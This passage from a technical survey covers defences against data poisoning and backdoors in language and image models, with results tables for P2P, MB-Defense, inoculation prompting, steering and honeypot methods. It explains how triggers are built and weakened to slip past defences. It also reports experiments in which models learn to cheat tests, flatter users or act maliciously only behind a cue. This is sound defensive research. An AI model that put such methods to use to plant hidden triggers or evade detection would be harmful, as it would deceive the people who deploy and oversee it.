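| AG News | 34.6% | 15.9% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| GSM8K | 23.9% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| AlpacaEval | 39.5% | 36.9% | 11.4% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 58.1% |

Antibody nearly eliminated harmful answers on the three narrow tasks but did worse than Lisa on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval result comes from a single run with five times as many passes through the data, so the cause is unclear. On GSM8K, the rate of harmful answers stayed between 1.0% and 1.3% as the share of harmful examples rose from 5% to 25%.

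Both stages reduced harmful answers on GSM8K. The penalty on harmful gradients alone cut them from 23.9% to 13.0%, adding the weights cut them to 4.4%, and adding the simulated harmful step cut them to 1.2%. The weights also lowered accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%, but the simulated step recovered about half of this loss.

Preparing the model took 5.8 hours instead of one hour on a single graphics card, but a company does this only once per model. Fine-tuning, which is repeated for every customer, took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. The protection also weakened when the learning rate was ten times the standard rate.

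Nguyen and colleagues tested openly harmful requests, which a model can recognise before it sees the customer's data. A poisoned film review would be harder to stop. With τ = 1, Antibody's weight equals TERM's weight at t = −1 divided by the probability of a refusal. Since a refusal is about equally unlikely for clean and poisoned film reviews, dividing by its probability would hardly help to distinguish them. Antibody might give a mislabelled review little weight at first, but would give it as much as a clean one once the model had learned the trigger.

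## Changing what the model learns from poisoned examples

Clipping, noise and weighting make a model learn less from some of its training examples. The fourth approach keeps every example at full weight but changes what the model learns to associate with it. The defender does not have to find the poison, and the model can still learn whatever is useful in a poisoned example, such as general coding skills from a program with a planted security flaw. If most examples mix good and bad behaviour in this way, deleting them would leave little to train on.

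Some of these defences add the defender's own harmless triggers. Others add an instruction, or a change to the model's internal activity, that accounts for the unwanted behaviour during training and is removed afterwards.

### A second set of labels

*P2P*, short for Poison-to-Poison, gives the model a second backdoor that the defender controls. The defender copies 20–30% of the examples, adds a fixed, harmless instruction to each copy as a trigger, and gives its label a new name. In one version, "negative" becomes "bad" and "positive" becomes "good". Let D be the original data, S the copied part, δ the harmless trigger and h(y) the new name of label y. The model then trains on both sets together:

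$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|+|S|}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \sum_{(x,y)\in S}\log p_\theta(h(y)\mid x+\delta)\Big]$$

When people use the model, the system adds δ to every input and converts the model's answer "bad" to "negative". The attacker's examples connect "cf" with the word "negative", which is no longer a valid answer from the model. For text generation tasks, the defender puts a fixed prefix before each answer instead of renaming a label.

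The table gives attack success rates on SST-2 for two 8-billion-parameter models. The poison rate was 5% for the grammatical trigger and 2% for the other triggers.

| Trigger | Qwen-3, no defence | Qwen-3, P2P | Llama 3.1, no defence | Llama 3.1, P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare characters | 99.8% | 6.0% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 3.6% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Grammatical | 94.3% | 12.1% | 99.8% | 10.7% |
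| Wording of the prompt | 100% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 9.5% |
| Several words in different parts of the prompt | 100% | 13.8% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Several types at once | 99.5% | 7.2% | 100% | 9.3% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 97.0%. Without attack success rates for models trained on clean data, it is hard to tell how many of the remaining successes are ordinary mistakes. On AG News no attack succeeded more than 2.0% of the time, but on a set of customer reviews some still succeeded almost 20% of the time. The method also worked for generated text. Success rates for attacks on maths answers fell from at least 85% to at most 0.8%, and the rate for an attack on summaries by Qwen-3 fell from 95.6% to 0.2%.

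P2P includes a proof that attack success tends to zero, but the proof assumes most of its conclusion. The proof expresses the success rate as αε + (1 − α)β, where α is the probability that the model uses the new labels, and ε and β are the probabilities of the target answer under the new and old labels. It then assumes that α approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, but the defence is in doubt because ε might not approach 0.

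Whether it does could depend on where S comes from. P2P describes S both as part of the suspect dataset and as text that the defender generates or collects separately. If S were a quarter of a suspect dataset of 6,900 reviews with 2% poison, it would include about 35 poisoned reviews, and their copies would connect "cf" with the new name of the target label. A defender who had that much clean text from a separate source could train on it alone, although P2P reports that training only on the reserved examples lowered accuracy on AG News by 8.5%.

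The protection also depends on the harmless trigger, without which the model would presumably still respond to the attacker's trigger. P2P is therefore better suited to a company that controls every input to its model than to one that publishes the model for others to run.

### Merging the triggers and breaking the link

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents MB-Defense, a method that protects text-generating models and needs the defender's own triggers only during training. The defender picks four rare words, plants each in 1% of the training examples, and replaces the answers in those examples with random words, such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron". The model trains on these examples along with any that the attacker has planted. Kim and Lee expect this training to merge all the triggers into a shared internal representation.

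In a second stage, the defender breaks the link between this representation and abnormal answers, using 128 examples that someone has checked by hand. For an instruction x with a good answer y, let x<sub>d</sub> be the same instruction with a defensive trigger, and y<sub>d</sub> the random words that go with that trigger. The loss is

$$L = -\log \pi(y \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

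averaged over the checked examples and the defensive triggers. Here π is the model's probability, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), and λ is 0.1. The first term keeps the model's ordinary answers good, and the second rewards it for preferring the good answer to the random words. Kim and Lee print the ratio itself inside σ, but they may have used its logarithm. With the plain ratio, the second term would have almost no slope when the ratio is near zero, which is when the backdoor is strongest.

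They tested four models with between one and eight billion parameters on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers. They poisoned 20% of it to make the model either abusive or unwilling to answer. One trigger was the style of text paraphrased by GPT-4o. The table shows attack success rates for the two largest models and, for Llama 2, the rate after training on clean data.

| Aim and trigger | Llama 2, clean data | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, MB-Defense | Qwen3-8B, no defence | Qwen3-8B, MB-Defense |
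|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse, rare word | 0.0% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 48.6% | 0.5% |
| Abuse, fixed sentence | 1.4% | 96.3% | 0.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Abuse, grammatical | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| Abuse, paraphrase | 0.0% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 60.6% | 0.0% |
| Refusal, rare word | 3.2% | 87.6% | 1.8% | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| Refusal, fixed sentence | 5.5% | 86.7% | 3.7% | 85.8% | 0.9% |
| Refusal, grammatical | 33.0% | 87.2% | 1.8% | 88.5% | 1.8% |
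| Refusal, paraphrase | 0.9% | 87.0% | 2.3% | 35.8% | 0.5% |

Most of this effect comes from the defensive triggers. When Kim and Lee trained the poisoned Llama 2 further on the 128 checked examples alone, three of the four abuse attacks still succeeded at least 80% of the time. However, the defence also makes models worse at following ordinary instructions. A clean-trained Qwen3-8B followed 90.4% of them correctly, compared with 76.6–88.9% for poisoned versions after MB-Defense, though the poisoning itself caused part of this drop.

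The method can fail with too few or too many defensive triggers. On Qwen3-1.7B, two or four triggers kept the success rate of every abuse attack below 2%. With one trigger, the grammatical attack succeeded 99.1% of the time. With six, the four attacks succeeded between 38.5% and 97.2% of the time, and the rare-word attack succeeded more often (78.9%) than it did with no defence (7.3%). Kim and Lee suggest that a model with too many triggers learns to respond abnormally to anything odd. A defender who does not know the attacker's trigger could easily miss such a failure, but might detect it by leaving one defensive trigger out of the second stage and testing the finished model on it.

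The evidence that the triggers merge is mixed. In Llama 2, the defender's and the attacker's triggers shifted internal activity in partly the same directions, with an overlap hundreds of times larger than for random directions. But in the abuse attack with a rare word, an unrelated string, "zxfv", overlapped with the attacker's trigger slightly more than the defensive triggers did (0.47 against 0.43), so the overlap may be partly because both are strange words. The evidence is better for the grammatical trigger, where the overlap was 0.29 for defensive triggers and 0.16 for an ordinary paraphrase.

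A related method can repair a model after training. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a suspect model, then train the model to answer safely when that trigger appears. They tested it on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 83.8% to 1.0% when the original backdoor's trigger was a random string, from 92.9% to 7.1% when it was Shakespearean style, and from 77.8% to 2.0% when it was a grammatical form. Training on refusals without the dummy backdoor left the rates at 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2%. The method also works when the defender plants the dummy backdoor during the original training.

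However, Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants. In their test, a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users hardly helped against one that made it comply with harmful requests. This seems to conflict with Kim and Lee's MB-Defense, where a dummy backdoor that made the model output strings of random words protected against both abuse and refusal. One possible reason is that Kim and Lee's attacker and defender both altered answers to ordinary instructions. In the failed test, the defender's backdoor affected harmless requests and the attacker's affected harmful ones, so the repair may not have changed how the model responded to harmful requests.

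### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting asks the model for the unwanted behaviour only during training. Two groups introduced it in October 2025, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

If an instruction to give a false label raises that label's probability from 0.001 to 0.9, the training push towards that label falls from 0.999 to 0.1, much as it does with DPoE's trigger-only model. The model may also learn to give the false label only when the instruction is present.

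Tan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They trained the model on GSM8K maths problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and it then used Spanish and capitals in other conversations too. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still used Spanish but not capitals.

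The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still learned to write insecure code but rarely gave malicious answers to other questions. The same instruction worked when the training examples showed cheating on tasks or harmless but unusual opinions about art.

Wichers and colleagues tested four other kinds of flawed data:

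- **Cheating on tests.** They trained Qwen-2-7B only on programs written to pass one visible test and fail others. With two of four instructions that asked for such programs, the trained model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training.
- **A shortcut.** Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data and tended to have low ones in the test. The best instruction restored most of the accuracy that the shortcut had cost Llama 3 8B.
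- **Flattery.** Gemma 2B learned to agree with users who were always right in training. Most instructions that told it the user was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later.
- **Toxic replies.** Four of five instructions reduced the toxicity that Qwen-2-7B learned from persuasive but abusive Reddit comments.

The wording of the instruction can matter a lot. In the flattery experiment, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying candidate instructions on the untrained model and choosing the one that most strongly elicits the unwanted behaviour. Instructions that elicited it more strongly also tended to protect the model better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This selection method failed for one base model, which did not follow instructions before training.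 It would also be hard to apply to an unknown backdoor, since the defender would not know what to measure.

### Inoculation against a backdoor

In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs, each written for a request containing a trigger (a special sequence of characters), and 6,000 secure programs for requests without it. Adding the trigger to unrelated questions then made the model give malicious answers.

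They tried five instructions. The trigger sequence lost most of its effect when the instruction described the model as evil only in the presence of that sequence. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" also worked, as did one that referred to unusual behaviour instead of evil. Instructions that did not mention a trigger, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", were much less effective. The defender can therefore use the method without knowing the trigger or which examples contain it, but has to guess that a trigger exists and roughly what it looks like.

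This test was easier than a typical attack in some ways, because half of the examples were poisoned and the trigger was a conspicuous string. An instruction about an unusual token does not describe a trigger such as a biblical style or a grammatical form, and Tan and colleagues did not test those triggers. They measured whether the backdoor spread to other kinds of bad behaviour, which is different from whether the model still wrote insecure code when it saw the trigger.

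### Preventative steering

Preventative steering replaces the instruction with a vector v that represents a trait, as in Concept Influence. To find it, researchers average the model's internal activity over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that show its opposite. During training, they add the vector to the activity h at one layer:

$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v$$

where ε is the strength. When people use the model, they leave the vector out.

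Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared steering with inoculation prompting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers and had another model rate its later answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. The average was 91.9 without a defence, 31.5 with inoculation and 37.5 with steering. To make the comparison fair, they chose strengths at which the two methods interfered by a similar amount with learning another trait. When the malicious answers were also in capitals, the model used capitals 99.4% of the time without a defence, 54.8% after inoculation and 50.8% after steering. Stronger settings removed nearly all the malice but also stopped the model from learning to use capitals.

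Inoculation did less well here than in earlier work partly because Grant and colleagues chose each example's instruction at random from three. In a test with flattery, the undefended model scored 94.1. Alternating among three instructions reduced the score to 41.1, while using a single instruction reduced it to 5.6 on average.

Steering was far better than inoculation at removing a trait the model already had. Grant and colleagues trained an already strongly malicious model on more malicious answers. Compared with undefended training, steering lowered the model's score by 61.0 points and inoculation lowered it by 0.7.

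Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found weaker protection. They trained three models on data that taught them to invent facts or flatter users, which raised the trait's score to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest vector, flattery still scored between 28% and 76%, and invention between 70% and 95%. Steering also affected behaviour it did not target. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector for invention reduced the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded from 72.3% to 4.4%, while in Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for flattery raised it from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run.

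Neither group tested steering on a backdoor. Steering might have the same weakness as the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in Tan and colleagues' experiment, because a vector that adds malice on every input also does not represent a trait that appears only with a trigger.

### How instructions and vectors protect a model

Grant and colleagues found that the two methods work differently. Without a defence, malicious training data pushed the model's activity further along the direction for evil. The vector reversed this push, while the instructions reduced it almost to zero.

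A simplified example shows how a reversal could happen. Suppose the malicious answers require an activity of 3 along this direction and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training raises the model's own activity to 3. If the vector supplies 2, training adds only 1. If the vector supplies 5, training lowers the model's own activity to −2, and the model ends up less malicious than it began. This would also explain how steering can remove an existing trait.

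Inoculation and steering also affected the loss differently. Inoculation made the malicious answers more likely and so lowered the loss, as its inventors had proposed. Steering could raise the loss at strengths that protected the model, so it cannot work only by leaving the model less to learn. The reversed push is not the whole explanation either, because when Grant and colleagues removed that part of the gradient, steering still gave some protection, though less than before, and inoculation worked as well as it had.

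They also tested whether any added cue would work, since a model could learn to be malicious whenever the cue is present. Random instructions, neutral instructions, a random vector and a vector for flattery each left at least 95% of the malice in place, so the content of the cue matters. But most of the malice that had survived the defences disappeared when the model's general instructions in testing differed from those in training. This suggests that part of the protection came from the change of setting, and that the malice could return in a setting closer to training.

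### Behaviour that survives behind a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that after inoculation with three datasets, models behaved well on standard questions but gave malicious answers when the inoculation prompt was present. Harmless instructions of a similar form had the same effect, even some with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that an instruction about writing code could bring out malicious answers in their inoculated models.

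Diluting bad data with good data had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, then asked them ordinary questions. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they also asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, which resembles the insecure code, it did so 22.3% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the rates were below 2.1% without the Python request and 31.2% with it. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the problem.

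This is a serious objection to inoculation as a defence against backdoors, because a backdoor is also bad behaviour that appears only with a cue. The defender may have replaced the attacker's trigger with one that ordinary users can set off by accident. Still, Dubiński and colleagues found that the methods often made bad answers less frequent even when the cue was present. Inoculation left less misbehaviour, though still some, when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

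### Stratified inoculation

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, blame part of the problem on giving every example the same instruction, because the model then never sees good behaviour without that instruction. Their method, stratified inoculation, uses a small set of examples that the defender is confident are clean. It pairs these with many different instructions that do not ask for the unwanted behaviour, including some that forbid it, and gives all other examples the inoculation prompt.

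Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested six combinations of models and traits, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and three runs for each combination. Only 5% of the examples were clean, but the researchers repeated these until they made up 25% of training. In all six cases, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often than with standard inoculation when instructions did not ask for it, including under types of instruction absent from training. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour.

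Repeating the small set of clean examples (5%) worked about as well as having 25% or 50% distinct clean examples without repetition. But repetition was not the only cause, because standard inoculation with the same repeated examples did worse. Even with this method, the behaviour was still more common than after training on clean data alone, averaged over all instructions that did not ask for it.

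The models still misbehaved when given the inoculation prompt itself. To weaken this effect, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some bad answers under that prompt with good ones. The misbehaviour fell roughly in proportion, so replacing half the answers removed about half of it.

Putting bad examples in the clean set substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while leaving good examples out did little harm. A defender can therefore include only clearly clean examples, which is easier than finding all the poison. A clean set of 5% of SST-2 would be 345 reviews, few enough to check by hand, but a human check would miss poisoned examples with correct labels. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not test an attacker's trigger, so it is unknown whether a few hundred clean reviews would protect against one.

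### What the defender must know

None of these methods requires the attacker's trigger, but they differ in what else the defender must know or prepare.

| Method | Needed before training or repair | Needed when the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| P2P | New names for the labels or a fixed prefix, and reserved examples that are preferably clean | The harmless trigger in every input |
| MB-Defense | 128 checked examples and a suitable number of defensive triggers | Nothing |
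| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's aim, with examples of bad and good answers | Nothing |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behaviour and, for a backdoor, of the general kind of trigger | Instructions unlike the inoculation prompt |
| Preventative steering | The unwanted trait, with answers that show it and its opposite | Nothing |
| Stratified inoculation | A description of the unwanted behaviour and a small clean set | No inoculation prompt |

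A defender can list some likely aims of an attack on a chatbot, such as making it abusive, unhelpful or willing to assist with crimes. An attacker who wants the chatbot to recommend one company's product, or to misreport one fact, would be much harder to anticipate. P2P and MB-Defense are better suited to such attacks because they do not require the defender to describe the behaviour.

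## Whether poisoned examples can be told apart from ordinary ones

Using a small model to absorb a backdoor, or a score to find one, works only if poisoned examples differ from ordinary ones in a way that training reveals. Liu and colleagues saw such a difference with DPoE, whose trigger-only model was confident of the target label on poisoned tweets while the main model was not. Other researchers have built defences on similar differences, mostly for images. But Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no difference is guaranteed, because a backdoor can look exactly like a natural feature of the data.

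### Faster learning in image classifiers

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) measured how quickly image classifiers learn clean and poisoned examples. It tested nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. For every attack, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. Poisoned images share a trigger and a label, while clean images vary and some are hard to classify.

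A defender can't simply discard the images with the lowest loss, because some poisoned images keep a high loss for a while and many clean ones eventually have a low one. Anti-Backdoor Learning widens the gap by changing the loss in early training to

$$L = \mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on one example and γ is a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for the training label. Above the threshold, training is normal. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps most clean images near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that many of them drop below it anyway.

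After 20 passes, the defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For another 80 passes, the model trains normally on the rest and uses gradient ascent to unlearn the 1%. If 10% of the images are poisoned, at least nine-tenths of the poisoned images remain in the normal training data. But unlearning a few of them can still break the link between the trigger and its label, because every poisoned image teaches the same link.

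Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Setting aside 1% was still fairly effective when half the images were poisoned, with success rates between 5% and 27% for four attacks.

But the speed of learning does not predict these results well. The three attacks the model learned most slowly succeeded less than 0.1% of the time against the defence. Of the attacks it learned quickly, one that blends a second picture into each image succeeded 16.2% of the time, and one that uses a different pattern for each image succeeded 18.5% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that blended triggers are hard to isolate because clean images can contain similar patterns.

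### A honeypot on the lower layers of a language model

In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested their defence on text. They first froze RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and trained a small classifier on the output of different layers, using SST-2 reviews of which 5% were poisoned. On the lower layers, the classifier's loss was soon very low on poisoned reviews and much higher on clean ones. Lower layers mainly represent words and phrases, which is enough to recognise a trigger such as a rare word or a biblical style, but judging sentiment requires the meaning that higher layers represent.

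The defence therefore attaches a "honeypot" classifier, consisting of one transformer layer and an output layer, to the model's first layer. If h is the probability that the honeypot gives to the training label, its loss is

$$L_{\text{honeypot}} = \frac{1 - h^q}{q}$$

With q = 0.5, each example's gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by √h. An example with h = 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient and one with h = 0.01 keeps 10%, which shifts the honeypot's training toward examples it already predicts well.

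The honeypot gets a head start of one pass. After that, the defence divides the honeypot's loss on each example by the main model's recent average loss, and excludes the example from the main model's training if the ratio is below 0.1. Suppose the main model's average loss is 0.69, the value for two equally likely labels. A poisoned review with h = 0.99 has a honeypot loss of 0.01 and a ratio of 0.015, so the defence excludes it. A clean review with h = 0.6 has a ratio of 0.74 and stays in. Keeping or excluding each example in this way amounts to detection, whereas DPoE only reduces the influence of suspicious examples.

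The table shows attack success rates for BERT on SST-2 and on OLID, the tweet dataset used in OffensEval. The honeypot figures are averages of three runs. Tang and colleagues did not report rates for models trained on clean data, so the table uses Graf and colleagues' rates for comparison.

| Trigger | SST-2, honeypot | SST-2, clean data | Tweets, honeypot | Tweets, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
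| Rare word | 10.9% | 8.3% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Fixed sentence | 8.0% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Grammatical | 29.0% | 27.2% | 30.1% | 3.2% |
| Style | 25.9% | 17.4% | 29.4% | 0.8% |

On SST-2, the honeypot comes close to clean training even for style attacks, 61.3% of which still succeeded against NPoE. On the tweets, the grammatical and stylistic attacks seem to keep much of their effect. Part of that difference may come from the target label, which Tang and colleagues chose at random.

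The results depend on where the defender sets the threshold. For the rare-word attack on RoBERTa, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 raised attack success from 6.5% to 34.6%, and raising it to 0.4 reduced clean accuracy from 93.7% to 83.5%. A defender without examples of the trigger would notice the loss of accuracy but not the rise in attack success.

### A removable branch

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* describes a method for image classifiers, including those trained from scratch. The method adds a side branch that connects the input to the final classifier through two or three small blocks. Training combines the predictions of the branch and the main network, and uses four additional loss terms to push the two apart. The defender then removes the branch.

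Early in training, the gradients from poisoned images were more than 20 times stronger in the branch than in the main network for a simple patch, and more than 1,000 times stronger for some other triggers. Gradients from clean images were about as strong in both. But the difference is temporary. Without the additional loss terms, the main network learned the backdoor too, and five attacks succeeded 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.5% when all four terms were used.

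The table compares attack success rates under this method and under Anti-Backdoor Learning on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, a common image network. Narcissus and PCBA are attacks.

| Attack | Labels of poisoned images | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Removable branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | False | 100% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Blended picture | False | 99.8% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Slight warping | False | 95.8% | 19.9% | 1.9% |
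| Different pattern for each image | False | 95.2% | 94.2% | 0.8% |
| Wave pattern | Correct | 64.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Narcissus | Correct | 99.4% | 41.7% | 0.3% |
| PCBA | Correct | 99.9% | 62.5% | 0.0% |

The comparison may be unfair to Anti-Backdoor Learning. On a collection of traffic signs, the wave pattern succeeded against it 100% of the time in the later paper, but only 5.1% of the time in the original paper by Li and colleagues. After training on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy was 70.4% in the later paper and 88.4% in the original.

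The branch has to be the right size. Against warping and the pattern that changes with each image, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time when the branch had two blocks, but between 65% and 86% of the time when it had one or three. A smaller branch did not learn the trigger reliably, while a larger one learned it quickly, but the rule for combining predictions then gave the main network too much weight on poisoned images. The paper proposes choosing the size to match the main network and adjusting it for new attacks, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether an adjustment is needed.

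### The opposite order in pretrained language models

In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) found that RoBERTa mostly learns the real task before the backdoor trigger. They therefore defend the model by training it less, using fewer passes over the data, a lower learning rate or fewer adjustable parameters. In one test on SST-2, restricting the trainable part of the model more tightly reduced the success rate of a rare-word attack from 97% to 8% and lowered accuracy on clean data by less than one point.

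This seems to contradict the honeypot experiments, which used the same model and dataset. Pretraining has probably already taught RoBERTa's upper layers most of what they need to judge sentiment, so the whole model learns the task quickly, while a small classifier on the first layer lacks that advantage and learns the trigger first. If so, the order depends on which part of the network is learning, and a defender who applied Anti-Backdoor Learning to a pretrained model might isolate clean reviews and make it unlearn the real task.

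The order that Zhu and colleagues describe has exceptions. Training with fewer passes or a lower learning rate hardly reduced the success of the grammatical trigger on AG News, perhaps because paraphrasing changes news items so much that the model learns the trigger early. Tang and colleagues tested this defence on SST-2 and found that fixed-sentence, stylistic and grammatical attacks still succeeded 52–61% of the time.

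Clean and poisoned examples may also differ in ways other than how quickly the model learns them. *GradSentry* (2026) treats each example's gradient as a matrix and measures how evenly its strength is spread across directions. In fine-tuning experiments on large language models, poisoned examples had more evenly spread gradients than clean ones, and removing examples whose evenness exceeded a threshold preserved performance on the clean task. The method has not been tested on pretraining.

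### Backdoors that are ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues show that an attacker can use a trigger that already occurs in the data. They pasted hats onto some images of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept the correct labels. The trained model was then more likely to classify other pictures as cats if they contained a hat. A photographer who often took pictures of cats in hats could have produced similar data innocently.

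An attacker may not need to add anything to the training data. Inserting a tennis ball into a picture can make a model trained on ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball", because many training images in that class show the ball as only part of the scene. Deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10.

Suppose thirty film reviews mention a certain director, and all are positive and correctly labeled. A model trained on them may learn that the director's name means "positive" and misclassify a negative review that contains it. An attacker could have written the thirty reviews, or the director could be good, and the dataset may not show which.

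Every defence must therefore assume something about the attack or the clean data. The honeypot, for instance, assumes that lower layers can detect the trigger but cannot do the task. Levine and Feizi's voting method trains each of its models on a small part of the data, so it assumes that a model can do well using only features that occur in many examples.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related result. Their detector only has to decide whether a dataset is poisoned, and it knows exactly how clean data is distributed. Even so, if the number of possible examples is unlimited, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack for which it does no better than tossing a coin. If there are |𝒳| possible examples, the number N that a detector needs is at least about

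$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where α is the acceptable error rate and β is how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> different 20-word texts. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the detector would need about 10<sup>39</sup> examples.

This rules out a detector that works for every attack and every kind of data, but real film reviews follow the patterns of ordinary English. A pretrained model has learned many of these patterns and can often recognise that a review labeled "positive" is hostile. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases. They also point out that almost all studies of defences test only poisoned models and do not report false alarms on clean ones.

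### Looking for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g<sub>φ</sub>(k) be a model's average output for the training label on examples with feature φ, when k other examples with that feature were in its training data. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

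They assume that if p training examples contain the trigger, its strength at a chosen fraction of p, usually half, exceeds that of any other feature that appears in p examples. They argue that an effective attack must raise the output a lot as k, the number of training examples with the trigger, goes from 0 to p, so the strength must be high somewhere in between. They add that a stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one first.

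To measure strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image z, they fitted weights W<sub>iz</sub> that estimate how much including image i changes the output on z. Poisoned images should strengthen one another, so the detector looks for the group G of p images that maximises

$$\sum_{z \in G}\Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i \in G} W_{iz} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i \notin G} W_{iz}\Big)$$

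where n is the size of the dataset. This measures how much more the group's members affect one another than outside images affect them, which avoids some of the trouble with scoring examples one at a time. An exact search would take too long and p is unknown, so the detector runs many approximate searches with different group sizes and flags the images that turn up most often.

In all eight experiments, removing the flagged images and retraining raised accuracy on images with the trigger from as low as 10.7% to between 83% and 85%, about the same as on clean images. But the detector removed 10% of the data in most experiments, even where only 1.5% was poisoned. At least 85% of the images it removed in those cases were clean, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

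An older defence, which assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight experiments. It did worse in the other two, which both used correctly labeled poison, so the better assumption depended on the attack. Accuracy on triggered images in those two experiments was 82.3% and 71.3%.

Training 100,000 models is possible with small image classifiers but would take far too much compute with large language models. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test the detector on text.

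### Where the assumptions fail

The argument for the strongest feature shows that strength is high for some number of poisoned examples, which may not be the number the detector uses. In the toy classifier from earlier, the first poisoned review raises the probability of "positive" by 6.1 points and the 173rd by only 0.02. Similarly, in one experiment with 5% poison, models trained on random halves of the data had already learned the backdoor fully, so another poisoned image made no difference and the measured strength was essentially zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem, but the researchers noticed the problem because they knew which images were poisoned.

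Weakening a trigger can make the poison harder for a honeypot defence to absorb without making the attack much less effective on an undefended model. Tang and colleagues weakened a fixed-sentence trigger by poisoning fewer reviews, giving half of the poisoned reviews their correct labels and including only three words of the sentence in each. Together, these changes raised the attack's success rate against the honeypot from 7.7% to 24.9%. Without a defence, the weakened attack still succeeded 91.2% of the time.

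A conflict between text and label is one of the clearest signs of poison, and correctly labeled poison lacks it. The removable branch worked well against such poison in images, but neither the honeypot tests nor those of Zhu and colleagues included it. The evidence for text therefore comes mostly from poison that a careful reader could recognise by its false label.

Useful features can also be easy to learn, so a defence that withholds easy examples may withhold those features too. When the removable branch and the main network had fixed, equal weights, some of this useful knowledge stayed in the branch, and clean accuracy was 82.2% instead of 89.8%. The method's changing weights recovered most of it. Even so, accuracy on the attacker's target class was 84.4%, compared with 90.8% for a model trained on clean data.

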